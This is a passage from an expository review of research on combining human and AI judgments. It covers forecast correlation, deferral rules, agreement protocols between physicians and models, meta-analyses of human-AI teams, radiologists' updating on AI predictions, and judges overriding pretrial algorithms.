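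The correlation of 0.96 may be weak evidence of shared mistakes. Suppose two people forecast yes/no questions, always giving 0.6 or 0.4, and each is on the right side 60% of the time. Their forecasts are independent given the outcome. If error is defined as the forecast minus the outcome, their errors have a correlation of 0.96, because both forecasts stay near 0.5 and both errors include the same outcome. Yet γ is zero, and combining their forecasts would help. The lack of improvement in the combined forecast is more direct evidence, but a cautious combination can leave useful information unused. Since the outcomes in both data sets are known, an ordinary regression of the outcomes on the two forecasts would show how much the model adds.

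### Calibration of human-AI teams

Averaging fails in the 15 cases because A's probabilities stop being calibrated once we know B's. A combination fitted to joint data corrects this for the forecasts it receives, but if the person answers only yes or no, it still has no information about how sure they were.

Assigning each case to either the person or the model avoids that loss, because the final forecast is always one that the person or the model made. Accuracy then depends on the deferral rule, which decides who handles each case. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a rule based on a calibrated estimate of the person's accuracy minimizes errors if and only if it separates the cases where the person is more likely to be right from those where the model is. The more finely a person's accuracy varies from case to case, the more information about that variation the rule must include. At the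 extreme, the rule would contain so much of the person's expertise that the person might no longer be needed.

If the person relies on side information, no rule based on the recorded inputs can meet the ideal. Suppose a model is correct for 70% of patients with certain inputs. Half of these patients can describe their symptoms, and a physician is correct for 90% of them and 40% of the rest. If the records do not show which patients can describe their symptoms, a rule can use only the physician's average accuracy of 65%, so it never defers to the physician. A rule that had this information would send the patients who can describe their symptoms to the physician and be correct 80% of the time.

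One remedy is to calibrate the model at each level of the person's confidence. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this idea to Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, who proposed it for people making decisions with a model's help. For instance, among patients about whom a physician feels 40% sure, the model's probabilities should match the outcomes. In the 15 cases, A would meet this condition if it changed its forecast to 1 where both had forecast 0.9, to 0 where they had disagreed, and to 0.5 where both had forecast 0.4. A would need B's forecast before it could make these changes.

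### Exchanging forecasts in rounds

Physicians and models could both revise their forecasts after learning the other's. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, a 1976 paper, the economist Robert Aumann showed that two perfectly rational people who start from the same prior beliefs, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates, must hold the same estimate. Real physicians and models do not share a prior, and exact reasoning of this kind is often computationally impossible. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace perfect rationality with a form of calibration:

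1. Each day brings a new case. The model receives some features, and the physician sees others, such as how the patient reacts to touch.
2. The model gives a probability.
3. The physician, having seen it, gives another.
4. They take turns revising until two successive forecasts differ by less than a chosen amount, ε.
5. Both learn the outcome, and the next day begins.

The guarantee requires conversation calibration. In each of the physician's rounds, the average outcome must be v over all the days when the physician forecast v immediately after the model forecast v′. The model must satisfy the same condition in its own rounds.

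Suppose A goes first in the original 15 cases. B's reply is calibrated in this sense if it is 1 when both started at 0.9, 0 when their starting forecasts differed, and 0.5 when both started at 0.4. A then has nothing to add, so it agrees. After one reply, their forecasts match those made from the joint data, although neither has shown the other its features.

#### Why agreement comes quickly

Suppose the physician replies with v after the model gives v′. Outcomes on such days average v, so replacing v′ with v lowers the mean squared error on those days by exactly (v − v′)², which is at least ε² if the parties still disagree. As long as they disagree on more than a fraction δ of days, each round therefore lowers the average error over all days by at least ε²δ. The error cannot start above 1 or fall below 0, so after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, the parties agree on all but a fraction δ of days.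 Longer conversations also end in more accurate forecasts, because every extra round has lowered the error.

With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds. That is far more than any physician would tolerate, but it is a worst case, and the 15-case example needed only one reply. If the parties exchange recommended treatments instead of probabilities, the limit is 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds. The data requirement is a more serious problem. Collina and colleagues give an algorithm that makes any model approximately conversation-calibrated, but the number of past cases it needs for their guarantee grows like 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion for these values.

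#### Agreement without full information

Two parties can agree on a forecast without using everything they jointly know. In the two-input example, Y is 1 when exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is 1. Suppose the model sees only X₁ and the physician sees only X₂. Each input alone is uninformative about Y, so both forecast 0.5 and agree immediately, even though they could determine Y by sharing their inputs.

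Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, identify when agreement is enough. Each party has a class of models that use only its own features, and the benchmark for the final forecasts is a joint class of models that use both sets of features. The weak-learning condition requires that, for every distribution of cases, if some model in the joint class predicts better than a constant, then some model in one party's own class also does, at least slightly.

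Linear functions satisfy this condition. A linear function of all the features is the sum of a part that uses the model's features and a part that uses the physician's, so its covariance with the outcome is the sum of the parts' covariances with the outcome. If the total is not zero, at least one part must covary with the outcome. In the two-input example, no linear function of X₁ and X₂ beats the constant 0.5, so the parties' forecasts match the best joint linear model. They fall short only of joint models that can represent "exactly one," and the condition fails for those models.

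The proof resembles the argument for LSBoost. Both parties make forecasts that their own models cannot improve, even among cases with the same pair of successive forecasts. After enough rounds, there are forecasts that neither party can noticeably improve within any level set. If a joint model could improve them in some level set, then by the weak-learning condition one of the parties could too, which is a contradiction. Later rounds do not raise the error, so over many cases the final forecasts are almost as accurate as the best model in the joint class. Collina and colleagues also prove that the condition is necessary for this approach, because whenever it fails, there are forecasts that a joint model can improve but neither party can improve alone.

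They also show that exchanging each party's best separate forecast once may not be enough, even for linear functions. Let U and V be two fair coins worth +1 or −1, and let the outcome be U. The model receives only the sum U + V, and the physician sees only V. The model's best forecast is half the sum, with a mean squared error of 0.5. The physician's best forecast is always 0, because V is unrelated to the outcome, so no formula that combines these two forecasts can improve on the model's. But a physician who learns that the model forecasts 0 knows that the coins differ and can reply with −V, which is exactly right. When the model forecasts 1 or −1, it is already right.

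Collina and colleagues present interaction as a way around the theorem of Peng and colleagues, which covers only rules that process fixed forecasts. But interaction alone would not be enough. In the 15 cases, B has to know that disagreement means no before it can reply with 0. It learns this from joint data the protocol gathers as it runs, including the outcomes revealed at the end of earlier days. Perfectly rational parties with a correct shared prior could skip this step, because their prior would already include how each party's information relates to the outcome.

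#### What the protocol asks of people

An algorithm can enforce conversation calibration for the model but not for the physician. If only the model is calibrated this way, each of its forecasts is still about as accurate as the physician's preceding one, or more accurate. The physician's next reply may undo any improvement, and experiments on people who see an algorithm's output suggest that it sometimes will.

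Some researchers therefore guarantee something other than accuracy. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) says it is still unclear how to guarantee that a human and an AI together will be more accurate on average than either alone, so it has them build a set of possible answers instead, such as a list of diagnoses. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), the AI should, with high probability, keep the correct answer if the human listed it and add it if the human missed it. Listing every possible diagnosis would satisfy both requirements, so the method looks for the shortest list that does. When the AI contributes only once, at the end, past cases are enough to set its cut-offs. Over several rounds, people change their proposals in response to the AI, so records from before they worked together no longer describe how they behave.

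## What happens when people do the combining themselves

Someone who sees an algorithm's forecast and also has private knowledge may have enough information to predict very well and still predict poorly. In the coin example, an expert who sees the algorithm's forecast, 3X, and knows U could always be right by predicting 3X + U. If the expert instead averages 3X with their own forecast, the result is worse than the algorithm's forecast alone, and the entire loss comes from how the expert combines the information.

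Most experiments measure only the result of this process. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people with the AI. The paper reports 370 comparisons as Hedges' g, a difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

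The result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust an AI. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and co-authors, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

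| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Someone who followed their own judgment on a random 22% of the hotel reviews, and the AI on the rest, would also be right 69% of the time. That score is therefore no evidence that participants knew when the AI was wrong. They also had little to contribute, since their own accuracy of 55% was close to chance. Choosing at random between their own answers and the AI's could not have reached 90% on the birds, so those participants must have had some idea of which answer to trust.

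The average was −0.23 overall, but it varied by type of task. It was −0.27 for tasks that required a choice between fixed options and 0.19 for tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, though the 0.19 comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. The comparison slightly understates how well the combinations did, because the higher of two measured scores is often higher partly by luck. But that would lower the figure of 0.46 too, so it can't explain why combinations succeeded when people were stronger than the AI.

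### How much information survives

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure available information separately from how well people use it. They define the value of a signal as the improvement an ideal decision-maker could get from it, compared with knowing only how common each outcome is. For example, the answers of the physician who is right about 70% of patients have a value of 0.04 under squared error, which is the amount by which the regression reduced the error. This value does not depend on how badly the answers do when taken literally.

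The same measure works for decisions that people make after seeing an AI's prediction. It shows how much an ideal decision-maker could learn about the outcome from those decisions alone. Guo and colleagues applied it to an existing study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes:

| Source | Share of the total possible value |
| --- | --- |
| AI predictions | about 65% |
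| Decisions by people alone | about 15% |
| Decisions by people with the AI | about 30% |

People would have preserved the AI's 65% by copying it, but their actual decisions kept less than half of that. Recalibrating the decisions would not recover the loss, because the measure already assumes the best possible recalibration. A manager who saw only the assisted decisions could not reconstruct what the AI had predicted.

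The total in this comparison includes only the AI's predictions, the human decisions and seven features that researchers had labeled by hand, such as blur or a flickering face. The videos contain other information, so 100% is not the most that anyone could learn by watching them. People and the AI appear to have used different evidence. Knowing whether a face flickered would have added more to people's decisions than to the AI's predictions, while the reverse was true of knowing whether the video showed someone with dark skin.

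Guo and colleagues also compared five image models with radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays. The outcome was whether blood tests showed signs of heart trouble, so radiologists weren't judged by other radiologists' opinions, as they were in the X-ray studies that used a panel's votes as the truth. For all five models, the model and the reports each contained information about the outcome that the other lacked. However, the radiologists may have known something about the patients besides the image, so the information they added could have come from inputs the models didn't have, patterns the models hadn't learned, or both.

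### Counting the same evidence twice

For a perfect reasoner who knows how two signals relate to the outcome, a second signal can never hurt on average, because the reasoner can ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* explains how an informative AI can still make a real person's decisions worse. Let v(H) be the value of what the human knows, and v(A, H) the value of that knowledge together with the AI's signal. What the AI adds is

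v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

A person who combines the AI's prediction with their own judgment gains v(A | H) minus a behavioral penalty, which is the extra loss from combining the two imperfectly. If the penalty is larger than v(A | H), the AI makes the person's decisions worse. Even for an accurate AI, v(A | H) may be small if the predictions mostly repeat what the person already knows.

The paper concentrates on correlation neglect, the mistake of treating the AI's forecast as independent evidence when it draws partly on the same facts. Suppose a quantity has a variance of 1, and each piece of evidence about it equals the true value plus independent noise with a variance of 1. A physician has 11 pieces of evidence. Three AIs have 3, 9 and 15 pieces, and each shares two-thirds of its evidence with the physician. A physician who neglects the overlap counts every shared piece twice. The mean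 squared errors are:

| Evidence the AI has | Physician alone | AI alone | Physician who counts shared evidence twice | Best combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 pieces, 2 shared | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.084 | 0.077 |
| 9 pieces, 6 shared | 0.083 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.067 |
| 15 pieces, 10 shared | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.059 |

The weakest AI makes the physician slightly worse, because it contributes one new piece of evidence and two repeated ones. With the middle AI, the physician does better than either the physician or the AI alone. The strongest AI does better by itself than the physician does with its help.

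The paper proves that this sequence occurs when the overlap is intermediate. With little overlap, even weak AIs help people who neglect it, though a strong enough AI does better alone. With a large overlap, assistance is never the best choice, and the best decision-maker changes directly from the unaided person to the AI as the AI improves. In the example, a physician who double counts shared evidence always gains from an AI if no more than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the physician's.

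The paper concludes that automation eventually wins if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. This follows partly from the assumption that, as the AI improves, about the same share of its evidence overlaps with the person's, so a stronger AI acquires most of what the person knows. In the last row, the physician has only one piece of evidence that the AI lacks, but the best combination still has a lower error than the AI alone. Replacing the physician would therefore still discard useful information.

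### Radiologists with predictions and patient histories

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how professionals combine evidence by asking 227 radiologists to give probabilities for conditions visible on chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. The main analysis covers two broad findings, one involving the lungs and one involving the heart and center of the chest. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with those of five experienced chest radiologists who had seen both the X-rays and the histories.

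The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 85% of the time, and a simple statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' unaided ones raised this to 88%. Among cases with similar AI predictions, radiologists also gave higher probabilities to the positive ones. They therefore had information that the AI's predictions did not capture, as did the radiologists in the study by Alur and colleagues.

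But showing them the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though it narrowed the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. Giving them the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%, but part of that improvement may reflect closer agreement with a panel that had read the same history, rather than better diagnosis.

Seeing the AI's prediction made little difference to radiologists' average performance because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. Performance improved when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero and worsened when it gave an intermediate one. It also improved among radiologists who had been uncertain beforehand and worsened among those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

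#### Two mistakes that partly offset each other

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights in a formula for how radiologists update:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds before seeing the AI).

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). An ideal reasoner would have b = d = 1 and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that is new. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, which means the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray.

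Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on a patient's X-ray, reads a reassuring history and estimates a 20% chance that the patient has the condition. An AI that detects the same shadow but lacks the history predicts 40%. The radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so if the AI's prediction reflects nothing else, the combined forecast should stay at 20%. Treating the AI's prediction as independent and giving it full weight would raise the forecast to 40%. With the estimated weights, it rises to about 28%.

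In this example, distrust of the AI limits the damage from double counting. Training radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them to allow for shared evidence, would make the forecast worse. Underweighting the AI is less harmful on its own. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone who makes only that mistake, and weighs their own evidence correctly, never does worse with the AI's prediction than without it, because they adjust their forecast in the right direction but not far enough.

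The researchers then sorted the radiologists' assessments by comparing two updates: the one that the AI's prediction would justify if it were independent, and the one it actually justified. Error here is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict of 0 or 1:

| Update that assumes independence | Share of assessments | Actual change in error | Change with ideal updating |
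| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right direction, not too large | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, too large | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The actual changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost zero. Ideal updating would have lowered the average error of about 0.22 by about 0.08. Some of that reduction would come from correcting the radiologists' own probabilities, because the benchmark is a model trained on the panel's verdicts.

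For these radiologists, it would usually be best to leave each case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring, and Wolitzky 2025), a later study of fact-checking, found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and show people its prediction for the rest, though showing the prediction added almost nothing. People responded too little to the AI mainly because they were overconfident about their own information, not because they distrusted the AI.

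The same habit appears when no machine is involved. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026) describes experiments in which people drew balls from an urn to learn about its contents. They gave a partner's draws 41% less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched. Distrust of the partner's reports can't account for that result, and explaining how an AI works may not be enough to change the habit.

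### The same weight for every case

Private information usually matters in some cases and not in others, so a person should vary how much they rely on the algorithm. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, tests whether people instead give the algorithm a constant weight, which the researchers call naïve advice-weighting.

Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of several products and is exactly right, except that one product in five has a promotion that raises its sales to 150. A manager who knows about the promotions forecasts 150 for those products, but is off by 20 on each of the others. Using the manager's forecast for promoted products and the algorithm's for the rest would be exactly right every time. If the manager instead combines the two forecasts with the same weights for every product, the best weight on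 the manager's own forecast is 61%. The manager then follows the algorithm too closely on promoted products, where the private information matters, and forecasts about 130 instead of 150. On the other products, the manager doesn't follow the algorithm closely enough and is off by about 12.

In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give the algorithm's predictions the same weight for every product, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. The radiologists had a similar loss but made a different mistake. Someone who gives private information the right weight on average can still lose most of its benefit by giving it too much weight in some cases and too little in others.

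### Judges who override an algorithm

Field data can show whether professionals override an algorithm only when they know something it doesn't take into account. In many US courts, an algorithm advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how accurate judges were when they overrode this advice. The data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

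Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Evaluating the overrides separately, instead of all decisions together, is close to the check that Meehl wanted for clinicians who claim to see broken legs. Courts learn only how released defendants behave, so Angelova and colleagues had to develop methods that account for this selective labels problem.

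A judge who does worse than the algorithm may still have useful information and simply override too often. However, overrides that are no better than random suggest that most of these judges had little information or did not use it. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the successful judges were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. If the difference between judges is stable, a court could give more discretion to those with good records of overriding, which would preserve information that a ban on overrides would lose.

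Judges also respond to an algorithm for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which only some cases came with an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes how risky a decision is for the judge, perhaps because it protects the judge from blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

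Elections had a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova et al., 2024) found that just before a reelection vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterward, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. A judge who follows an algorithm more often has therefore not necessarily learned to use it better.

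### Choosing answers by confidence

If people combine answers badly, a rule could choose between a person's answer and an AI's by comparing how confident each is. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule on questions about general knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered the questions, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. A majority vote of the people was right on 49.9% of the 952 test questions, and the model was right on 68.9%.

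The model answered each question 20 times and reported its confidence each time. The researchers took its most common answer, averaged the confidence of the responses that gave it, and adjusted the result to match the model's past accuracy. They did the same for people's confidence and tested several rules:

- Use the person's answer when the model's confidence is below a cut-off.
- Use it only when the model's confidence is below one cut-off and the person's is above another.
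- Use it only when the model's confidence is below a cut-off and no higher than the person's.

The best rules were right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 percentage points better than the model alone. The difference is about four questions out of 952, and the study was far too small to show that it was real.

Always choosing the correct answer when the person and the model disagreed could have gained more, since people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. Some of those were probably lucky guesses. If every question had four options, someone guessing at random would get a quarter of the 31% that the model missed, or about 8% of all questions. Many of the questions the model missed were also hard for people.

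Confidence failed because it was similar for the model's right and wrong answers. Matching confidence to past accuracy does not solve this, since a calibrated model can still report the same confidence in every answer. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. The rules therefore used the model's answer for 93% to 99% of questions.

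But people and the model did make different mistakes on some of those questions. In conversations where an AI might have a hidden aim, people noticed social manipulation, while the model detected technical threats. The kind of threat might be a better guide than confidence to whether to trust the person or the model.

#### Showing people the model's answers

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, for questions where the model was least confident. On 122 of these questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions the model had already answered correctly. People tended to settle on the first suggestion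 and discount the second, even when the second was right.

In another method, the model broke each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by about 42 points on a set of difficult science questions. It did not help detect deception, because the model divided up the wrong problem. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, it asked people about the gardening advice, not about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

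The participants were not experts, and the study used one small model. Physicians might correct more of a model's mistakes in their own field, and a stronger model would make fewer mistakes.

### Changing who combines and what they see

The most direct remedy is to combine human judgments and algorithmic predictions with a formula. In the radiology experiment, the statistical combination was more accurate than the AI, while radiologists who did the combining themselves gained nothing on average. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a similar benefit from a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because the two made different errors. The people and the models all worked from written cases, so the gain did not depend on anything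 only a physician at the bedside could notice.

A formula needs joint data and a human judgment for each case, and people may change their judgments because they know the formula will adjust them. For example, a radiologist who expects the formula to shrink extreme probabilities might exaggerate. Agarwal and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

When a person must make the final decision, it helps to show them what information the model did not use. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and co-authors told participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and prediction error fell by 25%. In a third, they encouraged people to stop averaging and adjust the algorithm's forecast only for their private information, which lowered error by 34%. For example, someone who knows that a score includes hemoglobin but omits blood thinners can adjust it only for the blood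 thinners.

Showing people where an AI can add to their own judgment also seems to help. Guo and colleagues had 421 people estimate house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. They used two AIs with almost the same accuracy, but one had about 75% more to add to people's own estimates because it used two features whose meaning the researchers had hidden from participants. Averaged over all the displays, this AI reduced people's error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other. When the display highlighted the features through which each AI added something new, the reductions were 6.9 points and 5.3 points, respectively. So people made little use of the extra information until the display pointed it out. The researchers had designed the task so that the AI would have something to add, whereas a hospital would first have to establish that its own AI does.

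These displays give people more specific help than an ordinary explanation of why an AI reached its answer. Ordinary explanations made no difference on average in the meta-analysis. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found a possible reason. Only 10 studies included a condition in which participants learned whether their answers were right, and the typical study lasted a single session. People who received explanations without this feedback did worse with the AI than the better of the two did alone (g = −0.31). When people received both, the average effect was 0.30, though the 95% credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. In a hospital, feedback may arrive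 weeks later or, for some patients, never.

Collecting the human judgment first keeps the AI from influencing it, but doesn't teach people how to combine it with the AI's prediction. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists diagnosed every patient without the AI before seeing its predictions, and their answers are part of the evidence for the misweighting. The benefit comes from recording the first judgment, which lets a hospital fit a formula for combining the two, run ExpertTest on what physicians knew by themselves, and check whether their later changes helped. If the hospital stores only the final decision, it can't tell whether a physician had nothing to add or had something to add but dropped it after seeing the AI's prediction.
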